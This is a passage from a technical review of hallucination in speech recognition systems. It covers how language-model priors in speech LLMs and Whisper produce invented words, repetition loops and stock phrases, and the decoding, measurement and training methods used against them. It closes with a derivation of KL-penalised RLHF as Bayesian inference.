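Designs differ in which parts they train. *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for LLM with Strong ASR Capacity* (2024) trained only a linear adapter between the encoder and the language model. IBM's team kept the encoder fixed and trained the adapter and LoRA additions to the language model. Full fine-tuning changes all of the language model's weights. On a half-billion-parameter model, Schmitt and colleagues got a word error rate of 6.69 percent with full fine-tuning and 6.80 percent with LoRA.

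Commercial systems mix these options. According to Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026), the developers first froze the encoder and trained the adapter and the whole language model on about 20 million hours of audio. After a stage on cleaner data, they froze the language model's own weights and trained the encoder, the adapter and a LoRA. The report says the language model contributes knowledge of many languages, world knowledge that helps with homophones and ambiguous names, and the ability to follow instructions. These linguistic and task priors can also override the audio.

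### No weight to turn down

Where shallow fusion has two scores and a weight between them, a speech LLM has only one score:

log P(words | audio, instruction) = sum over tokens of log P(token | earlier tokens, audio, instruction)

A single network weighs the audio against the earlier text, and training sets the balance between them. If the recognizer keeps transcribing "Maren" as "Karen", an engineer has no λ to lower to reduce the influence of the earlier text. The engineer can instead retrain the model, merge other weights into it as Futami and Kawahara did, or add an external score.

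In principle this could be an improvement, because a network, unlike a fixed λ, can learn to rely on the audio for a clear word and on context for a mumbled one. But it can also get the balance badly wrong on particular words. In *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined attention, the weights a network gives to different parts of its input. They used a small speech LLM with a 135-million-parameter language model, trained on 100 hours of audiobooks. For ordinary words, attention favored text in the early layers and shifted toward the audio in the deeper ones. For hallucinated words, it favored text in every layer, and almost none went to the audio.

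That fits with a prior overriding the audio but doesn't prove it, since attention weights are only a rough guide to what determined an output. The researchers also disabled parts of the network and found that the attention modules affected hallucinated words more than the other modules did. But the attention modules in this design carry both the audio and the text, so the test can't separate the influence of the audio from that of the text.

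The prior may also spread into the encoder. Xie, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR*, compared the encoder of the recognizer FireRedASR before and after joint training with a language model. After training, speech sounds were harder to recover from the encoder's output, and meaning was easier to recover. The encoder of another system, Voxtral, hardly changed. The measures are crude, but the FireRedASR result resembles Yang and colleagues' finding that much of a transducer's effective prior is in its encoder. If the encoder does hold part of the prior, running the language model without audio would miss that part here too.

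### The same language model, inside or outside

In March 2026, according to Saon and colleagues, speech LLMs held the top five places among open models on a widely used Hugging Face leaderboard. But the leading models were also trained on far more transcribed speech than most rivals, so the ranking doesn't show that they lead because of the built-in language model. *Speech Encoder Fusion for LLM-based Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) notes that a speech LLM often struggles to beat a dedicated recognizer.

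Schmitt and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University compared shallow fusion with a speech LLM, using the same 25,000 hours of transcribed speech (the Loquacious collection) and the same pretrained Qwen2 language models for both. For shallow fusion, they fine-tuned Qwen2 on the transcripts and added its score to a CTC recognizer's. For the speech LLM, they connected Qwen2 to an audio encoder and trained the two together. These are the word error rates on the Loquacious test recordings, with a CTC score added to the speech LLM's own in the third column.

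| Qwen2 parameters | Speech LLM alone | Speech LLM with CTC | Shallow fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 6.88 | 6.14 | 5.84 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.62 | 6.06 | 5.78 |
| 7 billion | 6.13 | 6.05 | 5.73 |

Shallow fusion outperformed the speech LLM at every size. Part of the gap came from Qwen2's vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, only 26 percent of which occur in the transcripts. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens fitted to the transcripts, the 1.5-billion-parameter speech LLM with CTC matched shallow fusion at 5.80 percent.

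Speech LLMs look less impressive next to an ordinary encoder-decoder with no pretrained language model. Its decoder had 133 million parameters, and it learned only from the transcribed speech. With CTC, it reached 5.93 percent, while the half-billion-parameter speech LLM with the smaller vocabulary reached 5.94 percent. Pretraining on text therefore helped very little on familiar kinds of speech.

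Unfamiliar speech gave the opposite result. On the leaderboard's eight test sets, the speech LLM with CTC averaged 10.29 percent and shallow fusion 11.06 percent, both with the smallest Qwen2. Here are the results by test set:

| Test set | Shallow fusion | Speech LLM with CTC |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings (AMI) | 21.11 | 20.06 |
| Earnings calls (Earnings-22) | 34.19 | 30.01 |
| Mixed web audio (GigaSpeech) | 12.95 | 11.59 |
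| Financial speech (SPGISpeech) | 5.62 | 4.45 |
| TED talks | 4.11 | 4.24 |
| European Parliament (VoxPopuli) | 6.00 | 6.23 |
| LibriSpeech clean | 1.52 | 1.95 |
| LibriSpeech other | 2.99 | 3.79 |

The speech LLM did better on the first four, none of which were in the training data, and worse on the rest. About two-thirds of its lead in the average comes from the Earnings-22 calls.

This is the best evidence in favor of building the language model into the recognizer, but both systems contained Qwen2, so it is not simply evidence for a strong prior. Schmitt and colleagues leave the cause open. One possibility is that a fixed λ suited the training domain but worked poorly in other domains, as fusion weights tend to. Another is that this speech LLM kept more of Qwen2's general knowledge because the researchers trained it with LoRA, whereas they changed all of Qwen2's weights for shallow fusion.

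The researchers also warn that public test sets may have leaked into the language models' pretraining data. *Speech Encoder Fusion* points to the same risk for LibriSpeech, whose audiobooks come from published texts. In its English tests, a language model that received only a recognizer's transcripts outperformed the speech LLMs, which received the audio. If a model saw a book in pretraining, that would help it transcribe the audiobook but not new speech such as a phone call.

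### Repeated phrases and joint CTC decoding

Some of the speech LLM's extra errors came from loops, in which the model transcribed most of a recording correctly but inserted a phrase and repeated it over and over. A handful of recordings often accounted for most of the inserted words. Loops occurred even in models where the researchers had fine-tuned all of the language model's weights.

The search settings made the looping worse. Schmitt and colleagues sometimes divided each candidate's log probability by its length, to stop the search from favoring short transcripts. Suppose a correct transcript has 20 tokens and a score of −20, or −1 per token. A loop adds 500 tokens at −0.01 each, because each is nearly certain once the pattern is established. The total falls only to −25, and the average improves to about −0.05 per token, so the looping transcript ranks higher. In the tests, with a beam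 of 32, some transcripts had more than 500 extra words. Without the division, the search dropped words instead.

Joint CTC decoding adds a weighted CTC score to the speech LLM's score at each step of the search. CTC has to assign tokens to audio frames in order, without going back, so a phrase repeated fifty times soon runs out of frames that could support it. Skipping clear speech also lowers the CTC score, because CTC would have to label those frames as blanks. This method brings back an adjustable weight and applies it to a score tied closely to the audio.

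With the half-billion-parameter model, joint decoding with CTC reduced inserted words from 1.59 to 1.16 percent and missing words from 1.53 to 1.17 percent, while substitutions rose slightly, from 3.75 to 3.81 percent. With the seven-billion-parameter model, insertions were already at 1.08 percent without CTC, and joint decoding reduced only the missing words. A plain implementation needed 68.9 gigabytes of memory for the half-billion-parameter model. Ignoring tokens with low CTC probability throughout the recording, and merging neighboring frames with the same label, cut this to 9.3 gigabytes and made decoding about ten times as fast, with no loss of accuracy.

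The researchers also ran the trained decoder without audio, much like the zeroing methods in the last section, but they added the resulting score instead of subtracting it. With the seven-billion-parameter model and CTC, this lowered the word error rate from 6.05 to 5.89 percent. Giving the prior more weight therefore helped when a CTC score kept the output tied to the audio. The loops were severe but affected only a few recordings, and lowering the prior's influence everywhere would probably have been the wrong fix.

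### How often speech LLMs hallucinate

The measured rate of hallucination depends heavily on the definition. Xie and colleagues counted a transcript as a hallucination only if it was more than 50 percent longer than the correct one and shared no words with it. By this standard, six existing models hallucinated on 0.007 to 0.014 percent of English recordings and on 0.3 to 1.8 percent of recordings that mixed Chinese and English. These rates leave out one of the main failures, because a correct sentence followed by a loop wouldn't count.

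Xie and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by training the language model to work with a fixed encoder before training the two together. This extra stage lowered the rate from 0.356 to 0.261 percent on mixed Chinese and English. On English, the rate fell from 0.014 to 0.007 percent, but nearly every model in the comparison had one of those two rates, which suggests that the higher rate represents two recordings and the lower rate just one.

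It's unclear whether larger language models hallucinate more. Yan and colleagues added a CTC signal and extra attention to the audio in their small speech LLM, which cut inserted words from 3.69 to 0.74 percent. When they increased the language model in this design from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, the word error rate fell from 6.58 to 4.69 percent, but the hallucination rate they report rose from 8.69 to 12.76 percent. They blame the larger model's stronger prior. The paper defines this rate as hallucinated words divided by words spoken, but the denominator must be something else, because the paper counts hallucinated words as a kind of inserted word, and the smallest model's inserted words came to only 0.74 percent. Schmitt and colleagues, by contrast, found that inserted words became rarer with larger Qwen2 models, although their largest model also differed in using LoRA.

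Training can teach a recognizer to report that a recording contains no speech. *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) lists non-speech recordings among the fine-tuning data, and the model has a separate output format for audio without recognizable speech.

### Letting the audio settle near ties

In IBM's method, a CTC layer on the encoder first drafts a transcript without the language model. If the CTC output is confident in every frame, the draft becomes the final transcript. Otherwise, the language model checks the draft and accepts it if every token has a probability above a low threshold, 0.2 in the most accurate setting. If a token fails, the language model keeps the draft up to that point and generates the rest.

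This lowered the average word error rate on the leaderboard's test sets from 5.75 to 5.58 percent. Without the language model's check, it stayed at 5.75 percent. Saon and colleagues found that the language model's own transcripts tended to be more fluent but less faithful. When a speaker in the European Parliament said "I declare particular interest", for instance, the language model added the missing "a". Under the draft method, the language model can reject an implausible word but can't replace a plausible word just to make the transcript more fluent.

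Likelihood-constrained acoustic reranking, from Kuang and colleagues, works the other way around. The language model proposes the tokens and an acoustic score picks among them. It targets unwanted translation, obeyed instructions, unsupported repetition and large omissions. The method needs no training and has three steps for each token:

1. Keep only the tokens whose log probability is within 0.60 nats of the top token's, which means at least 55 percent of its probability.
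2. Average the audio vectors, giving more weight to those that the last four layers attend to at this step, and pass the result through the language model's output layer. This gives every token an acoustic score.
3. Choose the remaining token with the highest acoustic score.

If a speech LLM gave "Karen" a probability of 0.62 and "Maren" 0.36, both names would pass the first step and the acoustic score would decide between them. At 0.70 and 0.28, "Maren" would be eliminated. The method can therefore correct the prior's mistake when the probabilities are close, but not when the model is confident in the wrong word. In most cases only one token passes the first step. With Qwen3-ASR, the method changed about 4 percent of tokens.

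Kuang and colleagues tested four speech LLMs on 8,800 cases where the usual decoding had failed, and used another language model to judge whether each failure remained. The method removed between 38.8 and 57.1 percent of failures, depending on the speech LLM, and changed error rates on ordinary speech by less than 0.2 points. But only 28.8 percent of the 3,997 removals produced faithful transcripts. Another 52.0 percent produced ordinary recognition errors, and the rest still counted as hallucinations when the researchers checked them against the reference. The method therefore turned about 13 percent of the original failures into faithful transcripts. About half of the removals on synthetic speech produced faithful transcripts, compared with 17 percent on real recordings.

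Replacing a transcript in the wrong language with one that has an ordinary error is still an improvement, but it is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the audio. On Qwen3-ASR, the full method removed 53.1 percent of failures. A competing method that chose among the same near-tied tokens by comparing the language model's layers, with no separate acoustic score, removed 46.0 percent. Much of the benefit may come simply from leaving the most probable path where tokens were nearly tied.

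The first step is essential, however, because removing the prior altogether did far more harm than the prior had. When the acoustic score could choose from the whole vocabulary, the word error rate on ordinary speech rose by more than 600 percentage points because the output filled up with extra words. The acoustic score comes from a single averaged vector and is too crude to produce a sentence.

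### When the unlikely sound is the right answer

Most transcription can tolerate some smoothing, and many users would prefer to have the missing "a" filled in. Smoothing is a problem for software that teaches pronunciation, which has to report the sounds a learner made, including the wrong ones, because a good language model favors the sounds the learner should have made.

In *Beyond Acoustic Sparsity and Linguistic Bias*, Geng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on recordings of non-native English speakers. In one recording, the text was "seemed broken or" and the speaker said something like "seem broken or-ah". A CTC recognizer with no language model attached put in the missing "d" and left out the "ah". The researchers replaced CTC with an acoustic model that labels every frame, so that brief sounds aren't lost as blanks, then connected it to various language models.

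In the table, F1 combines the share of flagged sounds that were wrong with the share of wrong sounds that the system flagged, and higher is better. The phoneme error rate is like the word error rate, but for speech sounds, and lower is better.

| System | F1 | Phoneme error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustic model alone | 62.39 | 17.48 |
| With Llama, 1 billion parameters | 56.87 | 15.85 |
| With Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 55.19 | 15.42 |
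| With Llama, expected pronunciation in the prompt | 40.52 | 13.55 |
| With a small language model trained on mispronunciations | 71.77 | 46.52 |

In the first four rows, each stronger prior lowered the phoneme error rate but made the detection of mistakes worse. Someone who chose a system by its phoneme error rate would therefore pick the one that misses the most mispronunciations. Learners pronounce most sounds correctly, so a system that leans toward the expected sound is usually right, but it tends to miss the mistakes the learner needs help with. With the expected pronunciation in the prompt, the share of mispronunciations that Llama missed rose from 41 to 71 percent.

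The large language models were trained on only a few hours of speech, which may partly explain why they performed worse than the acoustic model alone. But scarce data doesn't explain why performance dropped when the expected pronunciation was added to the prompt, because the model and the recordings stayed the same.

A language model can help if it has learned what mistakes sound like. The best detector used a two-layer decoder. During training, a helper network received the expected pronunciations and the labeled errors, and its training signal shaped the decoder. The researchers then removed the helper network, so the finished system never receives the expected text. The system outputs many extra sounds, which make its phoneme error rate high but do little harm to detection. The share of the score that comes from the acoustic model is still adjustable. Phoneme errors were lowest at a share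 of about 0.5, while detection kept improving as the share rose and beat the acoustic model alone only above 0.8. With the decoder's score alone, F1 fell to 36.83.

Geng and colleagues also gave Llama a prompt that marked which sounds the learner had mispronounced and listed likely substitutes, information that no real application could supply. F1 rose to 91.78, but Llama still transcribed 11 percent of the mispronunciations as the expected sound.

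## How can one tell whether a word came from the audio or from the prior?

Word error rate (WER) can't show whether a word came from the audio or the prior, because it only compares the output with a correct reference transcript. If a caller says "call Karen" and the recognizer writes "call Karen", both words count as correct, whether the recognizer identified the name from the sound or would have written it anyway because of the prior. WER also counts all wrong words equally, so it can't separate misheard words from invented ones.

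*Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) shows that hallucination rates can differ widely even when word error rates (WER) are similar. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 18.8 percent on Supreme Court recordings and 19.2 percent on medical conversations. When GPT-4o mini compared the transcripts with the references, it classed 15.4 percent of the court transcripts as hallucinations, but only 4.5 percent of the medical ones.

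A more direct approach is to change the audio and check whether the text changes too. Researchers have given recognizers audio with no speech, removed the sound of a single word, and moved or damaged whole recordings.

### Audio with no speech

If a recording contains no speech, every word in the transcript is a hallucination, which can be identified without a reference transcript. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 non-speech files, including silence, noise, and animal and machine sounds. It produced words for 40.3 percent of them. "Thank you" made up about 25 percent of these outputs and "thanks for watching" another 10 percent. A credit for subtitles by the Amara.org community appeared repeatedly. Such phrases are common at the end of online videos, and the researchers trace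 them to video transcripts in Whisper's training data.

The hallucinated text depended only weakly on the sound. When the researchers cut or extended 200 of the clips, it matched the text for the original clip in only 18 to 31 percent of cases. How often the model produced words varied greatly with clip length. It did so for 52.1 percent of one-second clips, 11.6 percent of ten-second clips and 62.3 percent of thirty-second clips. In recordings that mixed speech with other sounds, widening the beam from one candidate to five raised the rate of detected hallucinations from 19.5 to 28.2 percent. As with the empty transcripts in Chorowski and Jaitly's tests, a more thorough search found more bad answers that the model scored highly.

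Because the same phrases recur, a filter can delete many of them after transcription, though it has to keep "thank you" because people do say it. On another set of mixed recordings, deleting loops and stock phrases lowered the WER from 104.8 to 17.1 percent. Using a separate voice detector to remove the non-speech parts before Whisper processed the recordings lowered it to 8.0 percent.

The measured rate also depends on what counts as output. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested the same model on 42 clips of room tone. The model produced words for 61.9 percent of them and some output, if only a full stop, for all 42. Barański and colleagues had discarded outputs that contained only punctuation.

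Rates on ordinary speech are much lower. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, ran more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection on the language disorder aphasia, through the then-current version of Whisper. About 1 percent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38 percent of those included something harmful, such as violence or a false claim of authority. Whisper invented text more often for speakers with longer pauses, which fits the results on silence.

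Several projects in 2026 tried to remove the problem inside the model. Whisper estimates the probability that a segment contains no speech, and by default it discards the text when this probability is above 0.6. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, recorded the decoder's internal states for two groups of non-speech clips, those that produced text and those that correctly produced none. They then found the few directions that accounted for most of the difference between the groups. During transcription, they remove the part of the state that lies along those directions:

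new state = h − α × (h Bᵀ) B

Here h is the decoder's state, the rows of B are the directions, and α sets how much to remove. The hallucination rate, averaged over three sizes of Whisper and three sound collections, fell from 31.31 to 2.44 percent. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) describes a similar edit to the audio encoder.

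The decoder edit also made Whisper reject real speech. With large-v3, it discarded 10.5 percent of clean audiobook recordings as non-speech, and the WER rose from 4.06 to 12.95 percent. A version that edits the state only if Whisper already gives "no speech" a probability of at least 5 percent discarded 2.86 percent and had a WER of 6.17 percent. It left text on 4.09 percent of the non-speech clips. An external voice detector left text on 5.24 percent, but it discarded no speech and had a WER of 2.67 percent, so it looks like the better choice where an extra component is acceptable.

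The edit raises the no-speech probability, which can amount to little more than a stronger prior for silence. Zolkepli found the same problem in a Malay version of Whisper whose developers had added non-speech audio to its training. It wrote words for only 16.7 percent of the room-tone clips, compared with 59.5 percent for the model it started from. But when a synthetic voice spoke Whisper's stock phrases, the Malay model recovered 41.1 percent of them, compared with 68.0 percent for the original.

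To fix this, Zolkepli trained on both silent clips with an empty transcript and clips in which a voice really says "thank you for watching". Only the audio distinguishes the two cases, so the model has to use it. Across 33 pairs of training runs that differed only in whether they included the spoken phrases, including them improved phrase recovery in 32 pairs and reduced the words written for real voice-free recordings in 31. The best model wrote words for 2.4 percent of the room-tone clips and recovered 82.7 percent of the phrases. However, it still wrote words for 47.8 percent of the real voice-free recordings, and its average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 30.5 to 39.8 percent.

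### Removing the sound of one word

Tests without speech show what a recognizer does when it has no evidence. They don't show how much a particular word in an ordinary transcript depends on the sound. Sailor and colleagues, who silenced the audio under single words, turned the change in probability into a measure called Acoustic Evidence Contribution (AEC) in October 2026:

AEC = average over the word's tokens of [log P(token | earlier text, original audio) − log P(token | earlier text, edited audio)]

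The earlier text comes from the correct transcript in both runs, so only the audio differs. The zeroing approximation for the internal language model blanks out the whole recording, while AEC blanks out only one word.

Suppose that "Maren" is a single token with a probability of 0.9 given the full recording and 0.003 with its sound removed. Its AEC is log(300), or 5.7 nats. If removing the sound of "Karen" lowers its probability from 0.95 to 0.6, its AEC is 0.46 nats. Sailor and colleagues count a word as having low dependence on its audio if removing the sound cuts its probability by no more than a factor of two, which is an AEC of 0.69 nats or less.

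They sampled one word or short phrase from each of 8,927 recordings of TED talks, meetings and audiobooks. This table shows the averages over the three collections for single words:

| System | Correct words with low dependence (%) | WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo Next | 33.1 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-ASR | 33.8 | 7.2 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 36.4 | 9.8 |
| Voxtral Small | 37.5 | 9.1 |
| Granite Speech 4.1 | 43.7 | 5.2 |
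| MERaLiON-3-ASR | 48.7 | 8.1 |

Granite has the lowest WER and the second-highest share of words with low dependence. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.03 over the 18 combinations of system and collection. A moderate correlation could easily go undetected with only 18 points, but WER clearly can't replace this measure. Whether a system includes a pretrained language model doesn't predict the share either, since Whisper, which has none, is in the middle of the table.

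The measure responds to the right part of the recording. Removing a word's audio pushed 69.8 percent of the targeted words and phrases over the threshold, but only 1.33 percent of words at least two places away from them.

Sailor and colleagues also let each system transcribe the edited recordings freely. They ranked the correct words and phrases by AEC and divided them into fifths. Of the fifth that depended least on the audio, 76 to 83 percent still appeared in the new transcript, depending on the collection, compared with about 1 percent of the fifth that depended most. So the systems regularly write the expected word where the audio is silent. That word was correct for the original recording, but if the speaker had really paused there, the same output would be a hallucination.

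Low dependence on the audio is not in itself an error. After "thank you very", a listener needs very little sound to identify "much", and a recognizer that uses context this way makes fewer mistakes in noise. The formula also limits how high a likely word can score. If a one-token word has a probability of 0.6 without its audio, the audio can raise that to 1 at most, a factor of 1.67, so the word falls below the threshold however closely the recognizer follows the sound. AEC therefore can't distinguish a recognizer that ignores the audio from one in which the audio and the prior agree.

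Telling whether a word came from the audio or from the prior requires audio that contradicts the prior, as in Geng and colleagues' recordings of mispronounced words. *DEAF* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2026) created such conflicts for questions about tone of voice. When the words suggested one emotion and the voice another, none of seven audio-language models identified the emotion in the voice more than 14.6 percent of the time, though guessing among the four options would give 25 percent.

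A more important limit for hallucination is that AEC can't score words the speaker never said. It needs a correct transcript and the exact timing of each word, and an inserted word has no stretch of audio to remove.

### Moving or damaging the recording

Atwany and colleagues tested about twenty recognizers on speech increasingly unlike clean audiobooks. They measured the distance between two kinds of speech by comparing a model's average internal representations of the recordings. The hallucination rate rose almost linearly with this distance. The correlation was 0.91, slightly stronger than the correlation between distance and word error rate. Whisper large-v3's hallucination rate, for example, rose from 0.3 percent on audiobooks to 15.8 percent on speech recorded in homes.

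The study's hallucination rate is the share of transcripts that GPT-4o mini labels as hallucinations. On a difficult sample, GPT-4o mini agreed with a human annotator about 60 percent of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 71 percent of the time. The label also seems to cover errors other than fluent invention. On recordings with noise designed to mislead recognizers, GPT-4o mini labeled every transcript from HuBERT a hallucination, even though HuBERT is an encoder-only model with no decoder to write fluent sentences. In other tests, encoder-only models had some of the lowest hallucination rates relative to their word error rates.

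Koudounas, La Quatra and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Benchmark for Speech Foundation Models*, replace the single label with four scores. Their benchmark, SHALLOW, measures invented or missing words, differences in sound, grammatical damage and changes in meaning. The word score, for instance, is normally

0.5 × inserted + 0.3 × substituted + 0.2 × deleted

where each term is a share of the words, so an insertion counts most. In one medical recording, "i can not rotate my neck" became "i can rotate my neck". WER was about 16 percent and the word score was 3.3 out of 100, but the meaning score was 60.8.

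The scores also distinguish systems with similar WERs. Phi-4, a speech LLM, averaged a WER of 12.07 percent over the benchmark's speech collections, and Parakeet, a transducer, averaged 12.54 percent. But Parakeet did better on sound (15.3 against 17.9, where lower is better) and on meaning (13.3 against 14.4). The four scores rise and fall together at low error rates, but they diverge on very poor transcripts, where some move in opposite directions.

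But SHALLOW compares a model's transcript with a reference transcript, without using the audio. When Phi-4 turned "the ulna remains relatively stationary" into "the owner remains relatively stationary", it made the same kind of error as writing "Karen" for "Maren". The scores measure how far the transcript is from the reference, but they can't show whether the recording was unclear or the prior overrode a clear "ulna".

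Deliberately damaging the audio comes closer to answering that question. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) silenced 30 percent of each recording in a collection of about 26,000 short utterances, then counted the inserted words and measured what share of them came from repetition loops.

| Recognizer | Language model | Compression of the audio | Inserted words | In loops (%) |
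|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | learned from transcripts | – | 51,797 | 86 |
| Whisper large-v3 | learned from transcripts | – | 10,365 | 35 |
| Qwen3-ASR, 1.7 billion parameters | pretrained | low | 1,353 | 3 |
| Canary-Qwen | pretrained | medium | 4,552 | 30 |
| Granite Speech, 2 and 8 billion parameters | pretrained | high | 7,689 and 10,187 | 49 to 57 |

Wav2Vec2 is a CTC recognizer with no language model. Its insertions were mostly phonetic garble, and less than 2 percent were loops. Loops apparently occur only when the decoder conditions on its own output.

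Qwen3-ASR, a speech LLM, inserted by far the fewest words of any system in the table, so a stronger language model does not always mean more hallucination. Among the speech LLMs, those that compress the audio more heavily before it reaches the language model produced more insertions and loops. Ginjala and colleagues conclude that the encoder's design matters more than the size of the language model, but they acknowledge that the systems' training data also differed. Qwen3-ASR's training data included recordings without speech, which could explain much of its advantage here.

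### Is the prior too strong, or is the evidence missing?

Many researchers blame the prior. Yan and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models put too much weight on linguistic priors and their own previous output. Zolkepli writes that when acoustic evidence is weak or absent, "the prior takes over". This explanation involves weak evidence as well as the prior, since the lack of evidence is what lets the prior take over.

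The "call Maren" example shows why it is hard to separate the audio's influence from the prior's. Raising the language model's weight from 0.3 to 0.5 made "Karen" win by half a nat. The same would happen if the weight stayed at 0.3 and noise cut the recognizer's preference for "Maren" from 2 nats to 1. The transcript is the same in both cases, although only the first involves a stronger prior. Xie and colleagues describe hallucination in speech LLMs as a result of weak acoustic evidence, as in the second case. They say that when the encoder's output barely distinguishes the candidates, the language model's prior increasingly determines the result.

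Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, removed evidence inside the recognizer. They used a CTC model and a transducer, each with an encoder of 17 or 18 blocks in sequence, and bypassed one block at a time by passing its input straight on to the next. Bypassing a middle block had little effect, but bypassing the last one raised the share of transcripts flagged as diverging from the reference by 94 to 99 percentage points for the CTC model and by 42 to 88 for the transducer. Nearly all of these transcripts were flagged because they had no four-word sequence in common with the reference.

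Almost none of this looked like hallucination in the usual sense of fluent, off-topic fabrication. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 354 transcripts from these and related experiments and found no such cases. With the last block bypassed, 87 percent of the CTC model's transcripts were garbled, such as "yeah qra lack deonateed air li he gter", and 98 percent of the transducer's were repetition loops. Sayed and colleagues conclude that losing touch with the audio is necessary for hallucination but not sufficient. The experiment supports the claim that it is not sufficient, but its necessity follows from their definition, which treats hallucination as one form of losing touch with the audio.

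The zero is also weaker evidence than it looks. Only 120 of the 354 transcripts came from bypassing the last block, and another 120 came from bypassing a middle block, where the text stayed close to the speech. Both recognizers also rarely invent fluent text in normal use. The judge found 1 fabrication among the CTC model's 185 transcripts flagged as divergent, and 8 among the transducer's 116. A CTC model has little internal language model, and a transducer's is usually weak. Bypassing a block may also differ from removing evidence. Silence gives the decoder no information about words, whereas bypassing a block gives it a signal in a form it can't interpret, and the garbled text still contained traces of the real words.

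These results suggest that missing evidence usually triggers these errors and that the decoder's prior shapes the output. With little evidence, a recognizer with a weak prior produces garble or loops, while Whisper produces "thanks for watching". Calling Whisper's prior too strong is therefore slightly misleading, because its fault is giving too little probability to silence.

Training can create that fault. *HalluAudio* attributes it to a lack of training examples that explicitly teach a model when not to answer. *Balancing ASR and diarization in end-to-end LLMs for multi-talker speech recognition* (2026) describes a recognizer trained on meetings with overlapping, often unintelligible speech. It learned to fill such passages with repeated words like "yes", and kept doing so after the researchers removed those words from the training transcripts. To address this, they skipped tokens with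 a very high training loss, so that the model wouldn't have to learn text the audio didn't support.

A prior that is too strong would override clear speech. One way to test for this is to score the words from the audio alone, for example with a CTC layer on the encoder. If that layer scores "ulna" above "owner" but the transcript has "owner", the language model overrode the evidence. If it scores the two words about equally, the evidence was already lost. Reducing the language model's weight should also restore the right word in the first case and produce garble in the second. Kuang and colleagues' acoustic reranking is a rough version of this test, and most of the failures it removed became ordinary recognition errors, which suggests that the evidence was missing.

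The encoder may contain part of the prior, which complicates reading it to find out what came from the audio. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) took cases where context had influenced the output of Whisper and Qwen2-Audio and replaced the activity of individual parts of each network with activity from disruptive audio. Changes to the decoder restored the acoustically correct word in 126 of 153 Whisper cases and 147 of 251 Qwen2-Audio cases. Changes to the encoder were also highly effective, although damaging the encoder should make recognition worse if it carries only evidence from the audio.

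A better-controlled experiment would train several recognizers on the same speech with the same encoder, vary only the strength of the language model, and silence increasing amounts of the audio. If the prior is the main cause, invented text should increase with the language model's strength even on clear recordings. If missing evidence is the main cause, the recognizers should differ little on clear speech and start to invent text when about the same amount of audio is silenced. Repeating Sayed and colleagues' bypass on Whisper or a speech LLM would take less work. If those models invented fluent text, it would show that Sayed and colleagues' two recognizers produced garble and loops because their priors were too weak to produce fluent text.

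## Is fine-tuning with a KL penalty the same kind of combination?

Chatbot developers also combine a prior with a second source of information, but during training rather than while the system runs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first fine-tune a base model on examples of good answers. They then ask people to compare pairs of the model's answers, and train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. Finally, they train the chatbot to produce answers that get high scores from the reward model. For math problems, a program that checks the answer can replace the reward model.

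A model trained only to maximize reward does best by putting all its probability on the single output with the highest reward, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. A chatbot trained this way would tell the same joke to everyone who asked for one. A better reward wouldn't fix this, so developers usually add a KL penalty.

### The objective and its optimum

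For a given prompt, training tries to maximize

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

The reference model is a frozen copy of the chatbot from before this stage. It is often a fine-tuned version of the base model, but most of its preferences among outputs come from pretraining, so it can stand in for the base model here. The KL divergence is the average of log p_trained(y) − log p_ref(y) over the outputs y that the trained model produces, and it is zero if the two models are identical. The training objective subtracts β from the reward for each nat of divergence.

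The optimum follows from a little algebra. Both terms are averages over the trained model's outputs, so the objective is the average of

r(y) + β × log p_ref(y) − β × log p_trained(y)

where r(y) is the reward. Now define a new distribution,

p\*(y) = p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerator over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting it in gives

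objective = β × log Z − β × KL(trained model ‖ p\*)

The first term doesn't depend on the trained model. The second is optimal when the divergence is zero, which happens only when the trained model equals p\*. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses the same identity, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) derives the same optimum with a Lagrange multiplier.

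Comparing two outputs removes Z:

log [p\*(A) / p\*(B)] = log [p_ref(A) / p_ref(B)] + [r(A) − r(B)] / β

So the optimum is a log-linear combination. Each output keeps its log probability under the reference model and gains its reward divided by β.

### The reference model as prior, the reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues read this formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The reading is exact if r(y) is the log probability that a text y is inoffensive and β is 1. Then exp(r(y)) is P(inoffensive | y), and multiplying it by the prior and normalizing gives the posterior, P(y | inoffensive). Sampling texts from the reference model and keeping each one with probability P(inoffensive | y) would produce the same distribution. The reading also fits a hard rule that excludes any text with a curse word and treats all other texts as equally acceptable.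 Texts with curse words then get probability zero, and the rest keep their relative probabilities.

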